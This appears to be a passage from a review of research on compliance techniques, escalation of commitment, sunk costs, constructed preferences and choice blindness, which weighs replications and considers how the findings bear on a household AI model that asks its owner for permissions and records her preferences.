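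An earlier meta-analysis put the average gap between the two experimental requests at 4.4 days. At the students' rates, a participant would face about 40 to 50 other requests in that time and refuse 10 to 20 of them. If each yes made her think "I am helpful" and each no made her think the opposite, her self-image would change several times a day, and the experimenter's small request would have little effect among so many others. But studies find that most people's self-image is stable.

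Dolinski's figures come from 24 students at one school, but the problem would remain even if the rates were half as high. The figures rule out the idea that agreeing to one request changes a person's self-image until the next request arrives, but not a weaker version of it. In a randomized experiment, everyday requests reach both groups alike, so they make the difference between the groups less clear without removing it. People may also infer much more about their own character from writing to the authorities about homelessness than from telling someone the time. One could object that only similar requests count, and that few everyday requests resemble those in the experiments. Dolinski answers that many foot-in-the-door studies ask students to fill in questionnaires, and nine of the twelve diarists had received such a request within four days.

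### People on whom the first request has the opposite effect

Earlier work had found a stronger foot-in-the-door effect in people with a high preference for consistency. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) found that the effect could reverse in people with a low preference for consistency, making them less likely to accept the larger request after agreeing to the small one. If everyone inferred attitudes from behaviour in the same way, this preference should make little difference, so the finding suggests that motivation plays some part.

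Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found a similar split between people with and without a clear idea of who they are. They asked some undergraduates to sign a letter urging the president to help homeless people, then telephoned all the participants a few days later about a food drive. Being asked to sign the letter made students with a clear self-concept more likely to agree to the second request, and the others less likely. Bem's theory seems to predict the reverse, since people who are unsure of themselves should rely most on their own behaviour as evidence. Perhaps people need a fairly settled picture of themselves before another act can become a lasting part of it.

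Opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Suppose the assistant's first two requests raise acceptance of the third by 20 points in half of all owners and lower it by 10 points in the other half. The average rises by only 5 points, which looks harmless, but the first two requests have changed every owner's chance of accepting by at least 10 points.

### Cognitive dissonance and the 2024 replication

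Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, or when they act against a belief. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to get rid of this discomfort, often by changing the belief. This could explain self-consistency pressure. An owner who has granted two permissions and is about to refuse a third may feel a conflict, and saying yes would end it.

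Most of the evidence comes from a procedure called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to say something they don't believe. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a tedious task and then tell the next participant that it was fun. Students who received $1 for this later said they had enjoyed the task more than students who received $20. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie but $1 was not, so the students who received $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the task had not been so dull.

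Bem explained the same result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. In his account, someone who praises a task for a dollar probably means it, and the students drew that conclusion about themselves. In support, he showed that observers, who had no dissonance to reduce, could reproduce the pattern when they guessed the participants' attitudes. John Michael Sivacek questioned this evidence in a dissertation at Michigan State University because he suspected that observers take a large payment as a sign that the requested statement is objectionable. When chance determined the payment, so that its size was no longer such a sign, the pattern in the observers' guesses became much weaker.

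Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They reminded some participants that they were free to refuse, and instructed the others to go ahead. People who freely argue against their own view should feel more dissonance, and so change their attitude more, than people who can blame the experimenter. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students, compared with 30 in the 1983 experiment on which they based their design.

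At most of the universities, the topic was an increase in tuition fees, which students oppose. The researchers assigned participants to one of three groups:

1. The high-choice group wrote arguments for the increase, after the experimenter had reminded them that this was voluntary and they had signed a form to confirm it.
2. The low-choice group wrote the same kind of arguments, on the experimenter's instruction.
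3. The neutral group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other topics that a university committee might look into.

Afterwards, all three groups rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The reminder made people feel freer to decline. On another nine-point scale, the high-choice group rated this freedom at 6.50 and the low-choice group rated it at 4.44.

Having more choice made no detectable difference to participants' attitudes. The average rating of the fee increase was 2.60 with high choice and 2.66 with low choice, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the prediction. With roughly 1,400 people in each group after exclusions, the 95% confidence interval includes effects of up to about a tenth of a point in the predicted direction. Two earlier meta-analyses had estimated the effect at 0.51 and 0.81 standard deviations, or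 about one to one and a half points on this scale.

Vaidis and colleagues, like Freedman and Fraser, included noncompliant participants in their main analysis. Older dissonance studies often dropped participants who refused to write the essay or argued for their own side, and such people tend to hold the strongest views. A second analysis that excluded the noncompliant participants showed the same pattern.

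Critics argued that the low-choice group had not felt constrained enough. Its average of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale, so these participants may have felt dissonance too. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agreed that this is a reason for caution, and that modern consent forms may make every participant feel freer than participants did decades ago. But they found nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt freer still. Only three of the roughly 100 earlier induced-compliance studies they listed averaged more than 50 people per group, so selective publication could have inflated the earlier averages.

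In another reanalysis, critics found that among people who had argued for the increase, those who felt freer had more favourable attitudes. Sleegers and colleagues replied that students with strong views may feel less free when writing against those views and may also be harder to persuade, which would produce this pattern without any dissonance.

People who wrote in favour of the increase, whether or not they had much choice about it, did end up less opposed to it than people who wrote about something else. Dissonance in both groups could explain this, but so could ordinary persuasion, since they had spent up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees. The study had no group that read such arguments without writing them, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

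Sleegers and colleagues say that they tested one procedure and did not set out to refute the theory. Their result is only indirect evidence about the foot-in-the-door effect, because small first requests seldom ask people to act against their beliefs. But it weakens the case for the popular advice that a yes commits people more if someone first reminds them that they are free to say no. It is also a reason for caution about Burger and Caldwell's payment result until a large study has repeated it, since that result also depends on people taking responsibility for an act when they lack an outside excuse.

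### What would carry the owner's yes forward

Applying these experiments to the household assistant is conjecture, but each explanation picks out different questions as the ones likely to influence the owner.

If self-perception is at work, the user's earlier agreement should influence her most when she did something herself, such as choosing which appointments the assistant may move and watching it move them. Ticking a box during installation should have less influence, and so should granting calendar access in return for a free month of service. A remark like "You seem to like having things taken care of" would label her as someone who likes to delegate. She should also be more willing to delegate to other systems, such as a shopping app that has no record of her earlier permissions.

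Self-consistency pressure depends on reminding users of what they have already allowed, as in, "You already let me move your appointments, so may I pay the cancellation fees too?" This would work best on users who dislike contradicting themselves, and could put off others. The request should have less effect without the reminder, particularly if the user gave the earlier permission weeks ago and has forgotten it.

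Under the commitment explanation, a person's willingness to agree depends on whether the request looks like part of something already under way. An assistant might say, "We have finished two of the four steps in setting up your household. Shall we go on to payments?" The owner could say yes even if she has so far only agreed to the plan and not allowed the assistant to do anything. If she then moved to a different assistant, the plan would lapse and her willingness would end with it.

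The explanations also differ in how much the recorded yes shows about the owner's preference. An owner who now sees herself as a delegator would give a friend the same answer she gave the assistant. Her preference is real, even though the assistant's questions helped to produce it. An owner who only wanted to avoid contradicting herself might say yes to the assistant but tell a friend that she is uneasy about it. If she agreed because of the plan, her yes is some evidence of her view of this arrangement but little evidence of how she feels about delegating in general.

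Telling her that nearly every other owner allows purchases could make her more likely to say yes now, because it invites her to conform. But if Gorassini and Olson's finding carries over, she will infer less about herself from a yes that seems ordinary, so it may do less to make her agree to the next request.

An owner is most likely to resist when the assistant asks for permission to spend money within a minute of her giving it access to her calendar. The same asker makes both requests without a delay, as in the one condition where Chartrand and colleagues saw acceptance fall below the direct-request rate. Adaptive questionnaires normally ask one question straight after another too, but people who sit down to answer one expect more questions and may not mind. An owner who wanted a warning about clashing appointments and is asked for her credit card may refuse a permission she would have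 granted a month later, or even on the first day if the assistant had asked for nothing else. If the assistant then tells her that she prefers to stay in control, Kraut's results suggest she will be more likely to refuse the next request as well.

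## Low-balling and escalation of commitment

People can also stick to a decision after the reasons for it have weakened. Low-balling means getting someone to agree to a deal on good terms and then making those terms worse. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a course of action after it has gone badly, beyond what its prospects justify. In a foot-in-the-door sequence, by contrast, the requests are separate and the later one is larger.

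| | Earlier step | What the owner then faces | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | She let the assistant read her calendar | It asks to spend money | People who hear only the larger request |
| Low-balling | She agreed to a bill-paying service at $10 a month | The price turns out to be $12 | People who hear the $12 price at the start |
| Escalation | She has paid for the service for six months | Bills still go out late, and an upgrade might help | People with the same prospects who have paid nothing, or whose predecessor made the choice |

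Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, distinguish low-balling from escalation by whether the person has already paid. Someone who has agreed to buy a car at a discount has not yet paid, so she loses no money if she backs out when the discount is withdrawn.

### How much low-balling raises agreement

Robert Cialdini and colleagues published the first experiments on low-balling in 1978. In the best known, students agreed to take part in a study and only then learned that it began at seven in the morning. Eighteen of these 34 students complied, compared with 7 of 29 who heard about the early start before they answered. In a second experiment, 6 of 10 low-balled people complied, compared with 2 of 10 others, and in a third, 29 of 48 did, compared with 15 of 48.

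*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled these and 16 other published comparisons. Of the people who had first agreed to better terms, 53.7% (491 of 914) accepted the worse ones, compared with 32.6% (272 of 835) of those who heard the worse terms from the start. The difference is 21 percentage points (odds ratio 2.41, r = .21). Burger's pooled rates for the foot-in-the-door effect differed by only 8 points, although the two sets of experiments used different requests and participants.

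Burger and Caputo pooled the participants from all the studies. Pooling can mislead when acceptance rates and group sizes vary as much as they do here, but averaging the 19 differences gives almost the same answer, about 22 points. A more serious concern is that they included only published studies and did not correct for unpublished failures.

The technique seems to work only when the terms get slightly worse. In a 1989 experiment, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked everyone for a total of $2 for the American Cancer Society, either directly or after a smaller request. Of the people asked directly, 26.3% gave the $2. The rate was 40.5% among those first asked for $1.50, 18.9% among those first asked for $1, and 10.8% among those first asked for 50 cents. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the difference between the $1.50 group and the controls could easily be chance, but the fall from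 40.5% to 10.8% is less likely to be.

Burger and Caputo found the same pattern in the few other studies that allowed a comparison. When the request grew by at least half, 27.6% of people accepted after a low-ball and 35.5% accepted a direct request. That difference was not statistically significant, so large increases may cancel the low-ball effect rather than reverse it. To explain this, Burger and Caputo suggest that people may see a large increase as a trick and resist it, or may compare the new request with the original and find it unreasonable.

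### Saying yes out loud

In two experiments from 2003, Jerry Burger and Tara Cornelius tested whether low-balling works only if people state their agreement. The asker made the attractive offer but interrupted some participants before they could reply. These participants accepted the worse terms less often than those who said yes aloud. The interrupted participants resemble an information-only control because they heard the offer without agreeing to it.

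In one experiment, 39.7% of those who had said yes accepted the worse terms, compared with 15.7% of direct-request controls. In the other, the figures were 77.6% and 42.0%. But the interruption may also have kept some people from making up their minds, so the experiments don't show whether the spoken yes or the private decision mattered.

Burger and Caputo describe three possible explanations for this result. People may feel committed to the action, feel that they owe the asker what they promised, or worry about looking cheap or insincere. In two 1981 experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the higher cost, which suggests that the relationship with the asker matters. Cialdini's group found that low-balling worked only when people had been free to refuse the first offer. All three explanations can account for that too, since people feel less bound by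 a promise they had no choice about making.

### Staw's experiment and its replications

Escalation research began with Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business school students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The experiment varied two things:

- Some students chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for development. Others learned that someone else had already chosen.
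- After the investment, the chosen division either recovered or kept losing money, while the other division did the opposite.

The students then divided another $20 million between the divisions. Those who had chosen a division that later failed gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division received about $8 million to $9.5 million.

Staw's result suggests that people invest more to prove that their first decision was sound. Responsibility for that decision made much less difference after success than after failure. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that students who picked a division believed in it, whereas some of the others inherited a choice they would not have made. Belief in the division should have mattered after success too.

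Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants gave somewhat more to the chosen division if it had succeeded, whereas Staw's students who had made the first decision themselves gave more if it had failed. Responsibility for the first decision made no detectable difference (p = .83), and the combination of responsibility and failure had no detectable additional effect (p = .70).

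This replication was 50% larger than the original, but it was less sensitive than its size suggests. Białek and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between two halves of the sample. If only one of the four groups behaves differently, as in Staw's result, that group would have to differ from the rest by about half a standard deviation to be detected as reliably. Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their choice in writing, because it might improve people's memory of the choice. But writing a justification might also be what makes people want to defend their choice.

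Other replication attempts have had mixed results. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's register of replications, lists the Polish study as failed and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's claims about responsibility.

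The wider literature looks more favourable. Reviewers of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. The evidence therefore supports an effect of past spending better than it supports Staw's more specific claim about responsibility for failure. If responsibility does have an effect, it might not last. Staw's students made only one further decision, and experiments with several rounds of investment have produced little evidence that the extra spending continues.

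### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back. Standard economic theory holds that it should not affect later decisions. Arkes and Blumer tested whether people follow this rule with a story about an airline company that could spend its last research money on a plane invisible to radar, although a competitor had just started selling a better one. In one version, the company had already put $10 million into the project, which was 90% complete. In the other, an employee had only suggested the idea.

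| Version of the story | Would spend the money |
|---|---|
| Reader is the president, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Reader is the president, nothing spent so far | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another company, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another company, nothing spent so far | 2 of 37 (5%) |

These differences are very large, but past spending may not explain all of them. A nearly finished plane is more likely to fly than one that exists only as a suggestion, so readers had some reason to prefer finishing it. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students for the project's chance of financial success, the average answer was 41% with the earlier investment and 34% without it. They call the higher estimate inflated, but part of the gap may reflect the lower technical risk of a nearly finished plane.

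In another of their questionnaires, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But 44 of 86 students also chose it when both trips were free prizes. Some students may have assumed that a more expensive trip must be better, despite the story's description. When Arkes and Blumer gave the original question to 181 other students, only about a third chose the $100 trip. Students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course did no better than the others.

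The theatre experiment is more convincing because people spent their own money. The ticket seller at a university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

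The price was random, so keener theatregoers did not systematically pay more. But the statistical evidence is weak. The first-half differences were significant only in one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction, and would have missed the usual 5% threshold in two-tailed tests. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, although it left people with a much smaller sunk cost.

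Later experiments have produced mixed results on how often sunk costs affect real choices. Białek and colleagues cite a successful replication by Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, but also a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and a reversed effect when they made actual decisions. Answers to stories may therefore be a poor guide to what people do with their own time and money.

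### Competing explanations

According to the self-justification account, people invest more because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Staw's original result supports this. Arkes and Blumer's airline story supports it only in part. Readers escalated more when the company was theirs, but 64% still wanted someone else's company to finish the plane. If self-justification is the cause, giving the later decision to a different person should reduce escalation.

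According to the loss-framing explanation, people escalate because of how they experience losses, even if they have no wish to defend a decision. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer use the economist Richard Thaler's example of someone with a ticket to a football game deciding whether to go out in a snowstorm.

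Suppose that losing x dollars feels like −√x, that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $16, and that the game is worth +4. Someone with a free ticket is then indifferent, because 4 − √16 = 0. Someone who paid $9 for the ticket compares:

- Staying home: −√9 = −3
- Going: 4 − √(9 + 16) = 4 − 5 = −1

Going now feels better, although the storm and the game are the same, because the storm adds only 2 units of pain on top of the lost $9 instead of the 4 it would cause on its own. This happens only if she treats the ticket and the storm as one combined loss. If she has already written off the $9, she is indifferent again.

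A third explanation is that people continue because they hope to recover a loss that stopping would make certain. Staw (1981) argued in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that the possibility of recovery can lock people into a cycle in which each setback leads to a larger investment. This hope should be strongest near the end of a project, when a small further investment seems enough to finish it.

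People may also want to avoid waste. In another of Arkes and Blumer's stories, a printing company could buy an excellent second-hand press for $10,000. When the company had just bought delivery trucks, 77% of readers said they would buy the press. When it had just bought a new press instead, only 53% did, apparently because the purchase would have made the earlier one look wasteful. Sunk costs can therefore also stop people from spending money that they should spend. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of three later studies by Arkes, reproduced the results of two. In one of these, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

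Avoiding waste cannot fully explain why people persist after investing effort. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two preregistered experiments with a task designed so that stopping wasted nothing. People were still more likely to persist after either they or a partner had put in effort. They persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, though the researchers had not predicted this.

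That last result suggests that people are partly saving face. Mattei (2025), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, goes further, arguing that social pressure matters more than faulty reasoning because escalation weakens when there is no audience or obligation. Face-saving may even be sensible, since Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found in *Staying the Course* that others trust people who stick with a course of action. However, their participants escalated as often in private as in public, possibly because they were so used to thinking about how others would judge them that they didn't need an actual audience.

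### When continuing is the right choice

Continuing after a setback is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the household assistant's owner has spent $800 on a system that controls her heating, and finishing it would cost another $300. If the finished system will save her $500, she should finish. She will have spent $1,100 to save $500, so she would have been better off never starting, but her total loss will be $600 instead of the $800 she would lose by stopping now.

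If the system will save her only $200, she should stop, because finishing would add $100 to her losses. The only argument for continuing is the $800 she has already spent.

Stopping can also cost money. She should continue when

remaining benefit + cost of stopping > remaining cost

If an electrician would charge $150 to restore the old controls, finishing is right even when the system saves only $200, because $200 + $150 is more than $300, and the $800 does not affect this comparison.

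It can also be right to continue for a while to learn more. Suppose the system has a 30% chance of working and saving her $500, and otherwise saves nothing. Paying the whole $300 now would lose her $150 on average. But if a $50 trial shows whether it works, she can pay the other $250 only if it does. On average she gains 0.3 × (500 − 250) − 50 = $25, so she should pay for the trial even though the project will probably fail.

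Arkes and Blumer accept a version of this objection from Gregory Northcraft and Gerrit Wolf, who argued in 1984 that persistence is often reasonable in experiments where people wait for a reward. If a bus comes exactly every 20 minutes, someone who arrives at a random moment can expect to wait 10 minutes. After 15 minutes without a bus, she can expect to wait only 2.5 more. But if she suspects that the service has stopped, those 15 minutes are a reason to leave. To show escalation, researchers therefore need to know what people could reasonably expect from continuing, as well as what they have already spent.

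### A plan whose costs emerge

Suppose the assistant offers to handle all of the owner's bills for $10 a month, and she agrees. The next day, it reports that the service will cost $12 a month and that it also needs to see her bank statements. She agrees again. This has the structure of low-balling even if the assistant reported the new terms as soon as it discovered them, because she first agreed before she knew the full terms.

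Experiments support parts of this example. Low-balling works best when people have openly agreed, the same person asks both times, and the second request is only slightly more demanding. It also works when the asker removes an attractive feature of the deal instead of asking for more. If Burger and Caputo's rates applied to this case, at least 39% of the owners who accepted the new terms would have refused them at the start.

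That figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments had human askers and mostly concerned purchases, donations and favours. If the owner cares much more about her bank statements than about the extra $2, the change would be large and could lead her to refuse. Or she might accept because finding another service would take an evening. That is a good reason to continue, but it doesn't mean she is comfortable sharing her statements.

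### A preference profile that took an hour to teach

Suppose instead that the owner has spent an hour answering questions about how she wants her household run. Using the resulting profile, the assistant schedules her evenings badly. When it asks whether to keep the profile, she says the profile is mostly accurate. She has invested time and seen poor results, so her answer could be escalation.

She could also be making a sensible decision. If correcting the profile would take 20 minutes and save her two minutes a day, she would recover the time in ten days, but if it would save her only two minutes a year, she should leave the profile alone. If the profile has been wrong on only three evenings, she may reasonably want to see how it does over a few more weeks.

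If having spent the hour affects her answer, she may overestimate how well the profile will work, as Arkes and Blumer's readers may have done with the plane. She may also turn down a better profile that another service could build in five minutes, because accepting it would make the hour seem wasted. Arkes and Blumer's printing press story is the closest parallel, but it involved imaginary company money rather than an evening's effort.

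The evidence on effort is mixed. In the experiments with the waste-free task, people persisted more after working for something, but direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier effect of mental effort. None of these experiments involved people judging a description of their own preferences. Teaching a profile may produce a stronger effect than an ordinary task, because an owner who criticizes the profile also criticizes her own answers, or a weaker one, because she can blame the assistant for misunderstanding her.

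People who choose to spend longer teaching the system probably get a more accurate profile and have better reasons to defend it. To find out whether the hour of teaching itself matters, a designer would have to randomly assign the amount of teaching and make sure the profiles were equally accurate.

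## Preferences formed by answering questions

The owner of the household assistant may have had no existing preference for the foot-in-the-door effect to push her away from. Few people have decided what an hour of their free time is worth, for example, so most work out an answer when someone asks. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, and it depends on how the questions are asked and in what order. If the owner's first answer is partly arbitrary and she fits her later answers to it, her finished profile will look consistent, even though a different first question would have produced a different profile.

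### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the experiments that led psychologists to this view. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers compared pairs of bets like this one:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

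Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average, and picked each about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot.

If the gamblers had been consulting a ranking they already held, choosing and pricing should have produced the same order. One explanation for the reversal is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. In a later experiment, people reversed their preferences 41% of the time with cash prizes but only 24% with prizes such as a dinner for two.

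The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Others later eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic therefore limits his claim that people construct their preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, houses and surgery. Deciding what an AI assistant may do on its own is at least unfamiliar. The assistant could record one ranking of two services if it asks its owner to choose between them, and the opposite ranking if it asks what each is worth to her.

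### An arbitrary first number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested how a first answer affects later ones. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Although the amounts depended on an arbitrary number, their order was consistent, with more than 95% of the students valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

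Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. She could answer either way if asked whether she would pay $25. If she says yes, she has set a precedent, and a better bottle must now be worth more than $25 to her.

A second experiment comes closer to stepwise elicitation. Ninety students heard an unpleasant noise and then said how much they would have to be paid to listen to it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Half started with the shortest duration and half with the longest.

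| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money to hear a longer noise, but the group that began with the shortest noise asked for about 50% more for the same 300 seconds. The students had already heard the noise, so they knew what it would be like. The two groups' first prices were fairly close despite the difference in length, and each group then adjusted up or down from its first price.

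In another of the experiments, 44 students considered a suggested payment before pricing each of three different noises. Some saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others saw the reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three suggestions, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though the first group had just seen 10 cents and the second 90. The order should not have mattered if the students had treated the suggestions as information. An updating rule that ignores the order of the answers would not predict the gap between the two groups.

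Later attempts to move prices with an arbitrary number have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they failed to replicate the noise experiment. But Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies and described strong, consistent effects in the early ones and weaker, less consistent effects in later ones.

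These disputes concern whether an irrelevant number can set the first answer. They don't settle whether people fit later answers to the first one, however they arrived at it. Any first question about an unfamiliar matter might produce an arbitrary answer, even without an irrelevant number such as a social security number. But the direct evidence that the first answer carries over comes from small groups of students pricing noises, with a few dollars at stake, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain.

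### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing something may also change how much a person likes it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, then let each of them pick one of two as a gift. When the women rated the appliances again, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. Psychologists took this as evidence that people justify a difficult choice by changing their preferences.

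In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected items would widen even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose 100 women each rate a toaster and a radio at 5 out of 8. These ratings are imprecise, and half of the women actually like the toaster at 6 and the radio at 4, while the other half feel the reverse. Each woman chooses the appliance she likes more. If the second ratings are right on average, the chosen appliance averages 6 and the rejected one 4. A two-point gap has appeared without any woman changing her mind, because each choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed.

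To correct for this, Chen and Risen used a control group that rates everything twice and only then chooses. The choice cannot have influenced the earlier ratings, so if the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected options widens in this group, the widening must be an artefact. The gap did widen in the control groups in their experiments. Only the additional widening among people who choose after the first rating and before the second counts as a change in preference.

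Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names would appear on a screen too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense, so prior preferences could not affect the choice. Participants still gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those that a computer had picked for them.

Izuma and Murayama (2013) and Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled studies that addressed Chen and Risen's objection, and both still found some change in preferences. The later meta-analysis estimated the change at about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing seems to change preferences, though some of the change Brehm measured was probably an artefact.

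The part that Chen and Risen call an artefact is useful to an elicitor, because it means the choice revealed what the user already preferred. But one user's record mixes this with any change in preference caused by choosing. Suppose the owner rates two cleaning services equally, picks one, and a month later rates it far above the other. She may have liked it better all along, or come to like it because she picked it. She has also had a month of clean floors, which is a good reason to raise her rating.

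### Defending an answer one never gave

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that their stated choice has been replaced with another, and they often give reasons for the replacement. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by showing people pairs of photographs and asking which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 13% of these trials. When they missed it, many explained the choice confidently, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had.

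Choice blindness experiments also avoid Chen and Risen's objection, because researchers decide at random which choices to swap, and a swapped choice cannot reveal an existing preference. Johansson and colleagues found in 2014 that the swaps affected people's later choices between the same faces.

People catch more of the swaps when they have views on the subject. In an experiment on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked participants about current political issues and secretly altered some of their answers to show the opposite position. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers.

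Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also explained them. The shift was considerably larger among those who explained. Believing they had held a position therefore had some effect on participants, but finding arguments for it had more, perhaps because they partly persuaded themselves. An assistant that asks its owner why she preferred something may get a better record of her reasons, but it may also strengthen the preference.

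### Swapped answers in AI feedback

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the procedure to the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Fifty paid online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. On four of the 20 trials, the next page labeled the rejected response as the worker's choice and asked the worker to justify it. Workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none.

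The justifications suggest that far fewer workers really adopted the substituted response:

| What the worker wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

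In about a third of the trials, workers gave reasons for their real choice while looking at the other response. They may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. Only a fifth of the justifications clearly referred to the substituted content. In one of these, the worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the substitute, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

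Some workers may also have noticed a swap without reporting it, since online workers who want to finish and get paid have little reason to object. Criticizing the displayed response counted as detection only if the worker also said it was the wrong one. Overall, 40% of the workers showed some sign of awareness, including nine who reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models classified the justifications. Wu checked the classifications by hand, but says they would be more trustworthy if people independently rated a sample.

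The low detection rate does not show that the original choices were wrong. Ordinary annotation systems record the choice when the worker makes it, so a swap on a later page would not reach the training data. (In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on labels that he had corrupted himself.) Wu also didn't ask the workers to compare the same pairs again, so the study can't show whether the swaps changed their preferences. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the pairs may have been too close for the workers to have a strong preference.

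An AI assistant could create a similar situation by accident. Suppose it misunderstands an answer and later says, "You told me you prefer early appointments, so I've booked the dentist for eight." The user may accept this, particularly if she has no strong feelings about mornings. Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that she may come to prefer early appointments if the assistant also asks what she likes about them. Reading back a summary for the user to confirm is a common way to catch errors, but it works poorly if people tend to confirm the errors too.

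### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories, each of which calls for different treatment.

| Category | Where the answer comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view and answers to complete the task | Very different ratings of content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
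| Constructed preference | The person assembles a view from whatever stands out at the moment | The rating changes with wording or context | Improve the questions and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for example because the person misreads it | Ratings that suggest confusion | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
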